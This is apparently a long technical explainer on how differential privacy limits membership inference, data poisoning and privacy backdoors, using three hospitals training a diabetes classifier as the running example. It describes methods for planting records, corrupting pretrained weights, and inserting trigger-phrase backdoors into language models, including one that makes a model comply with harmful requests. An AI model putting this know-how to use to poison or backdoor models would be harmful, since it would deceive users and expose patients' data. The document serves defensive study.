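Secure aggregation is still worth adding. With it, the noise in the combined updates is 9.5C, which gives an ε of about 0.55 against anyone who sees only those updates. If the aggregation fails, each hospital's own noise still guarantees ε = 1. The victim in the attack by Boenisch and colleagues had no comparable guarantee, because it had relied on the other participants for most of the noise.

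If noise of 9.5C makes the classifier too inaccurate, the hospitals can jointly generate noise of 5.5C instead, using a protocol secure against malicious parties. Patients must then trust that no two hospitals collude. If nobody trusts a central server, letting it collect the raw records is hard to justify, however small an ε its operator promises.

Under any of these arrangements, Ms A's record stays readable at her own hospital, where someone with a stolen staff password can open it. Each hospital therefore still needs encryption and access control. It also needs assurance that nobody has altered the software that adds its noise.

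## Attackers who plant data to expose other people's records

Suppose Ms A is a patient at the second hospital, and a clerk at the first wants to know whether her record is in the training data. The clerk cannot open the second hospital's files, but can add invented patients to the first hospital's records and later query the finished classifier, as anyone can. The clerk is an active attacker whose goal is to learn private information. The hospitals' encryption does not prevent this attack, because the clerk breaks none of the protocol's rules.

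In cryptography, a padding oracle attack lets someone who can alter an encrypted message and watch how the recipient's system reacts work out what the message says. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding data to a training set can similarly help an attacker learn about other people's records, often dramatically, when the model is trained without differential privacy. Training with differential privacy limits this attacker by the same inequality that limits an attacker who only downloads the trained classifier.

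### A record that breaks a tie

The clearest example uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which does no training. It stores its records and classifies a new case by a majority vote of the labels of the k most similar ones. Suppose the hospitals use one with k = 5 to predict diabetes. The clerk knows Ms A's details, including that she has diabetes, and wants to find out only whether she is in the data.

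The clerk needs the classifier's answer to depend on whether her record is in the data. Planting many correct copies of her record would not achieve this, because the classifier would then answer "diabetes" whether or not she was there. Instead, the clerk plants four records with exactly her details, two labeled "diabetes" and two labeled "no diabetes", and a fifth that differs very slightly from hers and is labeled "no diabetes". Then the clerk asks the classifier about a patient with her details.

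| Ms A's real record | Votes for "diabetes" | Votes for "no diabetes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the data | 3 | 2 | diabetes |
| not in the data | 2 | 3 | no diabetes |

If her record is in the data, it and the four exact copies are the five nearest records, and hers breaks the tie. If her record is absent, the near-copy is the fifth nearest and breaks the tie the other way. The clerk is right every time, as long as no other real record is closer than the near-copy. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that, for some records, an attacker who plants nothing can do no better than random guessing against this kind of classifier.

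This classifier is deterministic and its answers depend on the data, so it cannot satisfy differential privacy. Suppose the hospitals let it answer only one question and make it give the opposite answer 26.9% of the time, like the phones under local DP. This version has ε = 1. The clerk's planted records still make the majority depend on Ms A, but the clerk's conclusion is now right only 73.1% of the time. With δ = 0 and even odds at the start, no other choice of planted records can make the clerk right more often at ε = 1.

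### Why the number of planted records does not matter

The limit follows from the definition in four steps:

1. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however strange, and not only for datasets that are likely to occur.
2. Take any collection of records other than Ms A's, including all the planted ones. Call it P.
3. P without her record and P with her record differ in exactly one record, so they are neighbours whatever P contains.
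4. The probability of any result the attacker might look for therefore differs by a factor of at most e^ε between the two, apart from δ, and so the earlier limit on the true-positive rate applies.

These steps are the same even if the attacker wrote all 59,999 other records. Damien Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, accordingly describes DP as modelling an attacker who can influence every record but one. The argument does not need group privacy, because the planted records are in both datasets. The number of planted records matters only when asking how far they can change the model's predictions.

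Step 3 assumes that the planted records would be the same whether or not Ms A was in the data. A dishonest employee at her own hospital might use a script to duplicate her row ten times if it exists. The two possible datasets would then differ in eleven records, and her guarantee would be ε = 11. Desfontaines excludes such insiders because somebody with direct access to the data could simply leak it.

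Data cleaning is a more realistic way to lose the guarantee. Suppose the hospitals treat any group of more than ten near-identical records as a software error and delete the whole group before training. The clerk plants ten near-copies of Ms A's record. If she is in the data, the group has eleven records and the filter deletes them all. If she is not, all ten planted records stay. The datasets that reach DP-SGD then differ in ten records, so a training run that on its own has ε = 1 gives her only ε = 10. The proof covers the cleaning only if the computation M includes it. A rule that looks at each record separately, such as deleting patients with an impossible age, does not cause this problem.

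### What planted data does to ordinary models

Neural networks rarely have clean ties to break, so Tramèr and colleagues needed another way to give one record a large influence. Outliers were already known to be the easiest records to detect, because a model's output on an unusual record depends heavily on whether it trained on that record. An attacker cannot change the target's record, but can make it unusual by planting copies with the wrong label. The network learns the wrong label from the copies. If the real record is also in the training data, it makes the network more likely to predict the correct label, and the attacker can see the difference.

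The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, using the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) described earlier. Planting eight mislabelled copies of a picture, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the TPR from 7% to 59% at an FPR of 0.1%. When the attack was set to find half of the members, it wrongly flagged 24% of the non-members without planted copies and 0.05% with them.

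In one example, models trained on a picture of a ship were between 99.99% and 100% confident that it was a ship. Models that had not trained on it were between 99.98% and 100% confident, so their confidence did not reveal whether the picture was in the data. After the researchers planted 16 mislabelled copies, confidence fell to between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original picture and to between 0% and 2.4% for the others. Any confidence above 2.4% then showed that the original picture was in the data.

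The attack did the most harm to the records that had been safest. Four planted copies raised the TPR from 0.1% to 43% for the 5% of pictures that were hardest to detect, but made little difference for the easiest 5%, where the TPR was already 73%. A patient with a common illness and typical test results is normally hard to tell apart from other patients, but she can't count on that if someone plants records aimed at her. The attacker doesn't need to know her record exactly. When the researchers planted and queried only a similar-looking picture, the TPR fell by a factor of less than 1.6.

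Planting data also helped attackers infer missing personal details and recover secrets. In a set of demographic records, 16 planted copies per person raised the TPR for inferring someone's sex from 1% to 30%, at an FPR of 0.1%. Without them, the attack did worse than guessing from population statistics. The researchers also hid six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models and ranked all million possible numbers by the likelihood each model assigned them. Planting reduced the median number of guesses needed to find the secret from 9,018 to 230.

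For that last result, the attacker planted 64 sentences, 0.3% of the dataset, and also chose the passage just before the secret, preferring text the model would predict poorly. An attacker might control that passage by sending somebody a message shortly before they type the secret. When the attacker did not choose the passage, the planted sentences made the search only about 3.5 times shorter.

In the experiment closest to the hospitals' situation, two parties each supplied half of the data. One party gave all its pictures the same label, which turned most of the other party's pictures into outliers. The TPR across all the victim's data rose from 9% to 16% at an FPR of 0.1%. This attack is much weaker than the one on a chosen target, but it affects all of the victim's data. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that secure multiparty computation is poor protection for training, because a party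 can follow the protocol and still choose data that makes the result reveal more.

None of these models had a DP guarantee. If one had, its ε would have needed to be at least 6.4 (ignoring δ) to allow a TPR of 59% at an FPR of 0.1%. At the hospitals' ε = 1, the TPR at that FPR could not have exceeded 0.28%, however many records the attacker planted.

### Tests of the defence

Tramèr and colleagues expected DP training to stop their attack, because it bounds the influence of any outlier in any dataset. They tested a simpler substitute, which limited each example's loss (the error the network tries to reduce) but added no noise. With the limit at 1, a single planted copy still helped the attacker somewhat, but more copies made the attack worse than planting nothing, because the real picture had too little influence on the model to counter them and stand out. However, the ordinary passive attack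 worked nearly as well as before, and so did the attack by a party that supplied half the data.

A clipping limit of 0.001 reduced the passive attack almost to guessing, but planting data still raised the TPR by up to a factor of three. The model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. These results are little evidence of how well DP-SGD protects, because clipping without noise gives no ε.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested planted data against DP-SGD in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*. They planted 1,000 mislabelled pictures beside 10,000 genuine ones to expose the members of one category. They measured the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. For one network, ResNet50, planting raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.93. With DP-SGD at ε = 3.1 and δ = 10^-6, the AUC was only 0.53, and the true-positive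 rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 7.4% to 1.0%.

The network's accuracy also fell, from 85% with neither planted data nor DP to 74% with both. Ordinary regularisation, a penalty on large weights, protected about as well and left accuracy at 81%, so Chen and colleagues thought it the better compromise. But they showed only that regularisation defeats the attack they tried, which in most of their experiments used a membership test that takes little compute. Regularisation guarantees no limit on what a better test would find. DP with ε = 3.1 keeps the TPR below about 22% at an FPR of 1% for any attack.

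The researchers also developed planted pictures that have correct labels and look natural, so a person checking the data would probably accept them. Without DP, these pictures raised the attack's AUC against ResNet50 to 0.86. With DP-SGD, it was again 0.53. A hospital that uses DP therefore doesn't need to spot the clerk's invented patients to protect Ms A, though it has other reasons to look for them.

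*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) found that DP training at ε = 1 reduced several attacks close to random guessing, but those attacks were passive, so the results don't show how well DP training protects against planted data. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studied models that make predictions from a table of labelled records supplied with each question, without further training. Planting 20 mislabelled copies of a target record in that table raised the average TPR at an FPR of 1% from 9.9% to 75.4%.

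Their defence, TabPATE, divides the private records among several copies of the model, called teachers, each of which labels invented records by vote. It adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the invented records, each with its winning label. Ms A's record goes to one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on each question. A clerk could plant records that make that teacher's vote depend on her, but the noise is designed to hide a single vote. At both ε = 1 and ε = 10, LiRA did little better than guessing. However, Wahdany and colleagues tested only passive attacks on the protected version, and at ε = 1 it had learned little. Its accuracy, averaged equally over the categories, was 55.6%, compared with 76.7% without privacy and 50% for guessing.

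The theorem covers planting without any such test, but a test would show how much of the permitted leakage an attacker can obtain, which matters most when ε is large. *It's Our Loss* (2024) reports that planting data in DP-SGD training revealed more leakage than earlier tests had, though still less than the theory allows. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports that with worst-case training sets, the measured leakage matches the theoretical limit if the attacker also sees every intermediate model. These studies measured leakage about the planted records themselves to check DP algorithms, but an attacker who controls most of the data could try to create similar worst-case datasets.

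Planting data cannot let an attacker learn more about a target than the DP limit allows, but it can bring the attacker closer to that limit. Ordinary attackers learn less than the limit allows because they don't know all the other records. An attacker who writes many of those records knows them exactly and can choose the ones that best expose the target.

### Guarantees that assume the attacker only watches

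If attackers are uncertain about most of the data, a publisher could count that uncertainty as part of the protection and add less noise. Several formal definitions allow this, but not all of them protect against planted data. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* uses a vote to illustrate the problem.

A thousand people vote yes or no, and each is very unlikely to vote yes. The organisers publish the number of yes votes only if it is above 100. An attacker knows how 100 of the people voted and wants to know how Ms A voted. If the attacker only watches, the 100 known votes are almost certainly all no and the total is far below 100. The organisers then publish nothing, so Ms A's vote is safe even without added noise.

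Now suppose the attacker controls those 100 votes and makes them all yes. One more yes vote then takes the total above the threshold. If each of the other 899 people votes yes with probability 1 in 100,000, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.9%. A published total of 101 is then about 111 times as likely if Ms A voted yes as if she voted no. An attacker who was 50% sure that she voted yes becomes 99% sure. If no total is published, the attacker knows that she voted no.

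Desfontaines defines two versions of DP for attackers with partial knowledge. Both look at the privacy loss given what the attacker knows about the other records. The active version requires the (ε, δ) limit to hold for every possible value of the known records, as if the attacker had chosen the worst one. The passive version averages over all values, weighted by how likely each is, so its δ includes the chance that the attacker happens to know something unusually helpful. In the example, the probability that all 100 known people vote yes is 10^-500. That case adds practically nothing to the passive δ, but it alone pushes the active δ close to 1.

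The passive and active versions are equivalent when δ = 0. The passive version then requires the excess probability above the e^ε limit, averaged over the possible values of the known records, to be zero. The excess is never negative, so it must be zero for every value with positive probability. The limit therefore holds for each value separately, as the active version requires. When δ is positive, the average can stay within δ despite a huge violation at an unlikely value, and an attacker who plants data can make that value occur.

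Even with a positive δ, an active attacker sometimes has no advantage over a passive one. Planting votes helped the attacker earlier because of the threshold, but it doesn't help if the organisers publish the exact total of 2,000 votes. An attacker who controls 1,000 of them can subtract those and learn the total of the other 1,000, just as a passive attacker who knew the same 1,000 votes could. Desfontaines proves that the passive and active versions of the definition agree for counts, weighted sums and several kinds of average, provided that the records are independent and the attacker knows a fixed set of them.

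He considers the passive assumption reasonable for censuses, phone polls and elections, where nobody is likely to inject many records. It would be a poor assumption for the hospitals, since each supplies about a third of the data. The much smaller ε that Lowy and colleagues derived for a less informed attacker also calls for caution, since a clerk who has written part of the data knows more than that attacker does. Ordinary DP does not need to assume that the attacker is passive or less informed.

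### Corrupted pretrained models

The hospitals might use DP-SGD to fine-tune a model that somebody else trained on their patients' records. Earlier concerns about this practice focused on the privacy of the people in the pretraining text. An attacker who supplies the model can also threaten the patients' privacy by preparing its weights so that fine-tuning reveals more than usual.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) trained pretrained models a little further so that they handled chosen target records abnormally badly (for image models) or abnormally well (for language models), while still working normally on other data. After the victim fine-tuned such a model, it treated targets in the fine-tuning data very differently from targets outside it, which helped the attacker tell which ones had been included. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a medical language model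 on hospital notes to which they had added invented patients with rare diseases. The corrupted weights raised the true positive rate for identifying targets in the fine-tuning data from 2.4% to 93.3%, at a false positive rate of 1%. After supplying the weights, the attacker only queried the fine-tuned model and had no access to the hospital notes or the fine-tuning process.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, built models that store whole training records. The attack builds on the method from the previous section, which recovers a record by dividing one part of a gradient by another. It uses "data traps", neurons that each respond to very few inputs. When one of those inputs arrives, the training step writes it into the neuron's weights and switches the neuron off, so later steps do not overwrite it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the attacker reads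 recognisable pictures and nearly complete sentences out of the weights.

DP-SGD limits both attacks. The attacker fixes the starting weights before the hospitals' training begins, so they are the same whether or not Ms A's record is in the data. The proof holds for any starting weights, just as it holds for any weights an interfering server sends out. *It's Our Loss* adds that the guarantee holds for worst-case loss functions, the formulas that score the network's errors during training. A trap can still fire on Ms A's record, but the change it makes to the weights has length at most C, and the noise masks it.

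However, a corrupted model can push the leakage close to the proven limit. The privacy analysis assumes a worst case in which one record contributes a gradient of length C in a direction where no other record contributes anything. This rarely happens with ordinary weights. Feng and Tramèr set the weights so that one unit near the end of the network responded strongly to the target and to nothing else. Whenever training drew the target, its clipped gradient went almost entirely to that unit's connections. Their attacker compared the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, without seeing any intermediate step, and measured leakage close to the limit. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) similarly chooses starting weights that make the ordinary records' gradients small, and reports much tighter measurements from the final model alone.

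At ε = 1 this hardly matters, because even with ideal weights, an attacker who starts with even odds can succeed at most about 55% of the time, as calculated earlier. At ε = 8 and δ = 10^-6, that limit is about 78% for a run like the hospitals', and the TPR can reach about 6% at an FPR of 0.1% (both calculated from μ ≈ 1.5). Feng and Tramèr conclude that such loose budgets are unsafe if the model's supplier is not trustworthy. They also point out that proving a smaller ε for releasing only the final weights requires assumptions about the model that rule out these backdoors. A vendor that cannot vouch for the weights it started from therefore cannot defend ε = 8 by saying that outsiders never see the intermediate steps.

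Wen and colleagues suggest that the original trainers publish checksums, short codes computed from the model file, so that users can detect copies a stranger has altered. Checksums don't help users detect a backdoor that the original trainer put in the model. The hospitals can avoid the risk by training from scratch, or accept it and keep ε small.

### Planting data to learn about everyone

The inequality doesn't help when the clerk wants a fact about all the patients together. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) showed in *Property Inference from Poisoning* how planted data can reveal how common a property is in the rest of the training set, even if the model isn't meant to predict that property.

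Suppose the classifier predicts whether a patient will be readmitted, and the clerk wants to know whether 5% or 15% of the other patients caught an infection during their stay. The clerk fills 3,000 of the 60,000 records with invented patients who were all infected and readmitted. The classifier learns from these records to associate infection with readmission. Real infected patients are readmitted less often, say 20% of the time in one group, so the more of them there are, the weaker the association becomes.

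| Real infection rate | Real infected patients | Planted infected patients | Share of the group readmitted, as the classifier sees it | Likely prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,850 | 3,000 | 61% | readmitted |
| 15% | 8,550 | 3,000 | 41% | not readmitted |

The clerk asks about several patients of this kind and works out the infection rate from the answers. In general, suppose planted records make up a share p of the data, a share t of the real records has the property, and a share r of those carries the label the attacker plants. Then the share of training records with the property that carry this label is (p + t(1−p)r) / (p + t(1−p)). Chase and colleagues proved that the attack succeeds with high probability if the learning algorithm is accurate enough and there are enough cases whose label is uncertain.

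In the experiments, the attacker saw only the model's predicted labels, without confidence scores. With 9% to 10% of the data planted, the attacker was right more than 90% of the time about properties such as the share of women in census data used to predict income, or the share of emails with a negative tone in a spam filter's training data. The attack could even tell how common a random feature was when it had no connection with the task. An earlier attack that read all the model's weights but planted no data was barely better than guessing on such a feature.

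DP-SGD's noise does not hide the infection rate from this attacker or from a passive one. The two possible datasets differ in 5,700 records, too many for group privacy to set a useful limit on what the attacker can learn. Chase and colleagues write that DP gives no guarantee in their setting, and that it could help only by making the model less accurate on both honest and poisoned data. Secure aggregation and trusted hardware do not help either, because they cannot check whether the records a hospital enters are true. Each of the three hospitals supplies about 20,000 records, several times as many as the clerk needs for the attack.

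## How far differential privacy limits data poisoning

Suppose the clerk at the first hospital no longer cares who is in the data and wants the classifier to make mistakes. The clerk adds records of invented patients, with Ms A's test results but the label "no diabetes", hoping that the classifier will miss the disease in her and in people like her.

When the clerk wanted to learn whether Ms A was in the data, the number of planted records did not matter, because both datasets in the comparison contained them. Now one dataset is the hospitals' clean data and the other is the same data with k planted records. The two differ in k records, so only group privacy applies. If a bad outcome has probability p after training on the clean data, its probability after training on the poisoned data is at most

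e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The bad outcome can be any event concerning the trained classifier, such as "it misses Ms A's diabetes" or "it calls every scan with a certain mark healthy". The clerk's method does not matter, only the number of records. Suppose that training on clean data produces a classifier that misses Ms A's diabetes in 1% of runs. At δ = 10^-6, the limits are:

| Planted records | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 0.1 |
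|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 55% | 1.5% |
| 5 | none | 1.6% |
| 20 | none | 7.4% |
| 46 | none | 99.6% |
| 47 | none | none |

At ε = 1, the formula gives a limit above 100% for five or more records. Applying the inequality to the good outcome instead gives a limit of 99.3% for five records, which is hardly better. Under the hospitals' add-or-remove relation, relabelling a genuine patient counts as two changes, so the clerk needs to relabel only three patients to push the formula's limit above 100%.

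The bound also depends on how reliable the classifier is without poisoning. If it misses a patient's illness in 10% of clean runs, then at ε = 1 two planted records can raise that rate to at most 74%, but with three the bound no longer limits it. Patients with unusual illnesses therefore have the least protection, because a classifier is most likely to make mistakes on them.

### The theorem and its proof

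Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a version of this bound for any goal that an attacker can express as a number. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the learning algorithm, including the distribution of the noise, but not the noise that a particular run will draw. It may change, add or delete up to k records. A cost C measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, and the attacker tries to make the expected cost J as small as possible. If C is never negative and δ = 0, then for clean data D and poisoned data D′

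J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof is short:

1. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the integral, over all thresholds a ≥ 0, of the probability that it exceeds a. So J(D) is the integral of Pr[C(M(D)) > a].
2. "The cost exceeds a" is an event concerning M's output. If D₁ is D with one record changed, differential privacy gives Pr[C(M(D)) > a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C(M(D₁)) > a] for every a.
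3. Integrating both sides gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D₁), so one change can reduce the expected cost by a factor of at most e^ε.
4. Repeating the argument for each of the k changes gives e^(−kε).

An attacker who wants to divide the expected cost by τ must therefore change at least (1/ε) ln τ records. At ε = 1, halving the cost takes at least one record, and dividing it by 100 takes at least five. At ε = 0.1, the minimums are seven and 47, and an attacker may need to change more. Ma and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants errors of any kind rather than a particular result. They give this attacker a negative cost, in which case changing k records can multiply the expected error by at most e^(kε).

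The theorem is weaker when δ is positive. It then applies only to costs with a fixed maximum, and the attacker may be able to reduce the cost to zero, which is impossible when δ = 0. Suppose the cost is 1 if the hospitals' classifier recognises Ms A's diabetes and 0 if it misses it, and the average cost on clean data is 0.99. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the lower limit on the average cost reaches zero at 15 planted records.

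Ma and colleagues also designed their own attacks, which had less effect than the theorem allows. They suggest that the theorem may be loose, because it relies only on the privacy guarantee and not on how the model learns, or that their attacks may have been too weak. The same two explanations are possible when membership inference attacks at a large ε do worse than the theoretical limit.

### How much poison an attack needs

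A limit that ends after four records would be useful if attackers could plant only a handful, or if a handful were enough to do harm. The best evidence on how many records an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They planted documents that taught the models a backdoor, which made them produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

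Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of planted documents, not their share. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size they tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

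The same pattern appeared during fine-tuning. A fixed number of planted examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

None of these models had a DP guarantee. The backdoors were also simple, and the study did not test whether they survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. So 250 worked for a few backdoors in ordinary training, and the number could be higher or lower for others.

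Even so, 250 documents is far more than the DP guarantee can cover. If an outcome has a 1% probability without poisoning, VaultGemma's ε of 2 per sequence limits that probability to 55% after two planted sequences and gives no useful limit after three. At the length used in the study, 250 documents would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. To limit the effect of even 250 records on such an outcome, ε would have to be about 0.018 or less.

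At ε = 1, group privacy therefore gives a useful limit only for numbers of planted records at which this attack failed anyway. The limit still has some value, because it also applies to attacks that nobody has tried, and attacks on a single chosen case need far fewer records. Sixteen mislabelled copies of a picture of a ship were enough to make the models of Tramèr and colleagues misclassify it, whether or not the models had trained on the original. But a hospital that supplies 20,000 records could plant thousands, and no reasonable ε gives a useful limit against that.

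### From a bound to a certificate

Doctors would rather know whether they can trust a particular prediction than how much a probability might rise. Certified robustness offers this through a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most k training records. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) derived such a certificate from DP in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*.

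Imagine that the hospitals repeat the whole training many times with fresh noise and average the classifiers' confidence in each possible answer. Call the average for the leading answer F_A and the average for the runner-up F_B. After k changes, F_A can fall to no less than about e^(−kε) · F_A, and F_B can rise to no more than about e^(kε) · F_B. The leading answer must stay ahead if F_A is more than e^(2kε) times F_B. With the δ terms included, the prediction is safe for every k below

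K = (1/2ε) · ln[ (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) ]

If the averages are 99% for "diabetes" and 1% for "no diabetes", K is 2.3 at ε = 1, so the certificate covers two records. The hospitals can extend this to three records because their classifier has only two answers, so the runner-up has to reach 50% to win, and the first table shows that three records can't raise it that far.

A smaller ε improves the certificate only up to a point, because the extra noise also makes the classifiers less confident. When Xie and colleagues had 200 participants train a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the certificate covered the largest number of dishonest participants, roughly four, at an ε of about 0.63 per participant. The model classified 97% of clean images correctly at that setting. On a harder task, telling aeroplanes from birds, they found that the best ε was about 0.15.

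The certificate applies to the averaged prediction, not to the one classifier the hospitals publish. A single classifier is covered only by the probability limits in the first table, and a run may produce a poor classifier even on clean data. Averaging also weakens privacy, because every run uses the patients' records again. Xie and colleagues averaged 1,000 models to measure certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right and that the certificate covers. They point out that simply adding up the privacy losses gives 1,000 times the ε of one model. Even with the best accounting, keeping the total at ε = 1 would take about 32 times as much noise in each run as training a single model would. The hospitals can hardly use the same models to offer doctors a prediction certified in this way and patients an ε of 1.

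The certificates also assume that the clipping is done correctly. In Xie and colleagues' version for whole participants, a trusted server clips each participant's update and adds the noise, so the certificate holds whatever a participant sends. Their version for single records assumes that poisoners run the agreed training code and tamper only with their data. If each hospital clips and adds noise itself, as the three would without a trusted server, a malicious hospital could skip the clipping and corrupt the model without limit, though Ms A would keep her privacy.

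### Using the whole privacy curve

The factor e^(kε) makes the limits look weaker than they are. The hospitals' ε of 1 describes the privacy loss in rare, near-worst runs, and group privacy multiplies that loss by k, as if all k records reached it in the same run.

Gaussian DP gives tighter limits for the same training and noise as in the first table. For the hospitals' run, μ is about 0.24 for one record and about 0.24k for k records. If an outcome has a 1% probability on clean data, that probability can rise to at most 1.8% with one planted record, 8.6% with four, 13% with five and 53% with ten. With two possible answers and 99% average confidence, the prediction is safe against nine planted records instead of three.

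*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) turns this idea into an exact method. It uses the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. If p₁ is the probability of the leading answer and p₂ that of the runner-up, the prediction is safe when

max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

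Here δ(ε) is the profile for k changed records. The first term is the lowest value p₁ can fall to, and the second is one minus the highest value p₂ can rise to. Every point on the curve gives a valid limit, so the method picks the best one. Existing privacy accountants can compute the curve.

The paper strengthens the certificate further by checking each combination of additions and removals separately. An attacker who makes 100 changes might add 100 records, remove 100, or add 60 and remove 40, and there are 101 such cases in all. Each case has its own curve, and a single curve that covers all of them is looser than any one attack requires. For DP-SGD, the resulting certificate is the strongest possible for a method that does not look inside the model.

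The paper also corrects *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023), which reported DP-SGD certificates more than twice as large as previous ones. Its group-privacy argument assumed that the gradient sum would change by at most C, however many records the attacker changed. Changing r records can change the sum by r times C, so the certificates for more than one record were too large.

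Suppose the clerk plants ten records and each lot includes each record with probability 0.01. About 9.6% of lots contain at least one planted record. The corrected version of Liu and colleagues' argument treats each of these lots as if it contained all ten. This is valid but very pessimistic, because about 9.1% of lots contain exactly one planted record and only 0.4% contain two or more. The privacy-profile method uses these probabilities. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it certified more predictions than the earlier analysis.

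A larger dataset also helps. If the hospitals kept the same noise, lot size and number of steps but had 1.5 million patients instead of 60,000, each record would be in a 25th as many lots, and μ would fall to about 0.0096. With 250 planted records, the probability of an outcome could then rise from 1% to at most 53%. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack hardly grew with the dataset, so DP could in principle give a meaningful limit at that scale, though a 53% limit would still be too weak to reassure a patient.

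### Training on separate partitions

Certificates against poisoning do not require DP. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains an ordinary classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. A hash function assigns each record to a part using only the record itself, so adding a record does not move any others. One planted record therefore affects only one classifier and can change at most one vote.

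Suppose the hospitals use 100 parts of about 600 patients each, and 80 classifiers vote "diabetes" and 20 vote against. The clerk has to change 30 votes to force a tie, so the prediction is safe against 29 planted records. The proof uses no noise or probabilities, and it holds for the prediction doctors actually receive.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 planted images, but at least half of the CIFAR-10 images against only nine, probably because CIFAR-10 takes more examples to learn. A classifier can learn the digits from a small part of MNIST, but classifiers trained on a small part of CIFAR-10 are poor and often disagree when they vote. Wang et al., in *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the classifiers' training sets overlap in a structured way. This raised the share of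 certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a traffic-sign dataset, without reducing accuracy on clean data.

There may be little room for better defences of any kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Partition voting with that learner would come within a constant factor of this limit. If 600 patients are enough to recognise diabetes, 60,000 records could withstand roughly 100 planted ones. The conjecture is unproven, but it suggests that no choice of algorithm would protect the hospitals from a clerk who adds 3,000 invented patients.

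The 2026 paper on privacy profiles describes partition voting in terms of DP. Picking one of N parts at random and training on it satisfies the DP inequality with ε = 0 and δ = k/N for k changed records. With 100 parts, δ is 1% for a single record, which is far too large for privacy. The same guarantee works well against poisoning because k/N grows only linearly with the number of planted records, while the factor e^(kε) from a nonzero ε grows exponentially. Each planted record adds only a small chance of a changed answer, so a vote with a clear majority can tolerate many of them.

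The table compares the certificates for two possible answers, treating the average confidence under DP-SGD and the share of votes as equal:

| Average confidence, or share of votes | DP-SGD at ε = 1, first bound | DP-SGD at ε = 1, whole curve | Voting, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 records | 3 records | 29 records |
| 95% | 2 records | 6 records | 44 records |
| 99% | 3 records | 9 records | 48 records |

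In practice the two will not be equal, since a classifier trained on 600 patients makes more mistakes than one trained on 60,000 with noise. DP-SGD can also match voting's guarantee if it uses enough noise. The settings in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* imply an ε of only about 0.2 at δ = 10^-6 for its DP-SGD runs on CIFAR-10. At that level, a prediction with 99% confidence survives nearly 50 changes to the training data, about the most that voting over 100 parts can guarantee. The experiments started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and the certificates do not cover poisoning of that earlier training.

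Both approaches require training many models. Voting needs one for each part, and DP-SGD needs many repeated runs to estimate p₁ and p₂. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by analysing a single training run. At each step, the method calculates a region that contains every set of weights an attacker could have produced with a permitted number of changes. If all weights in the final region give the same prediction, the prediction is safe. The method never certifies an unsafe prediction, but it may miss some safe ones because the calculated region is larger than the true one.

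### Altered test inputs

Neither DP training nor partition voting limits what an attacker can do by altering the input to a finished classifier. The DP inequality compares two training sets. Once the hospitals have published the weights, the classifier is a fixed function, and a tiny change to a scan may still reverse its prediction. A smaller ε does not rule this out, because the training noise hides patients' influence and has no direct connection with how smoothly the classifier responds to new scans.

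In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and later shows the model an input with a trigger. The certificates cover only the poisoning. They guarantee that the classifier treats a scan with the trigger as a classifier trained on clean data would. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, for voting, that this defeats a backdoor only if the trigger would not fool the model without poisoning. A sticker that covers the tumour, for example, would fool any classifier, even one trained on clean data.

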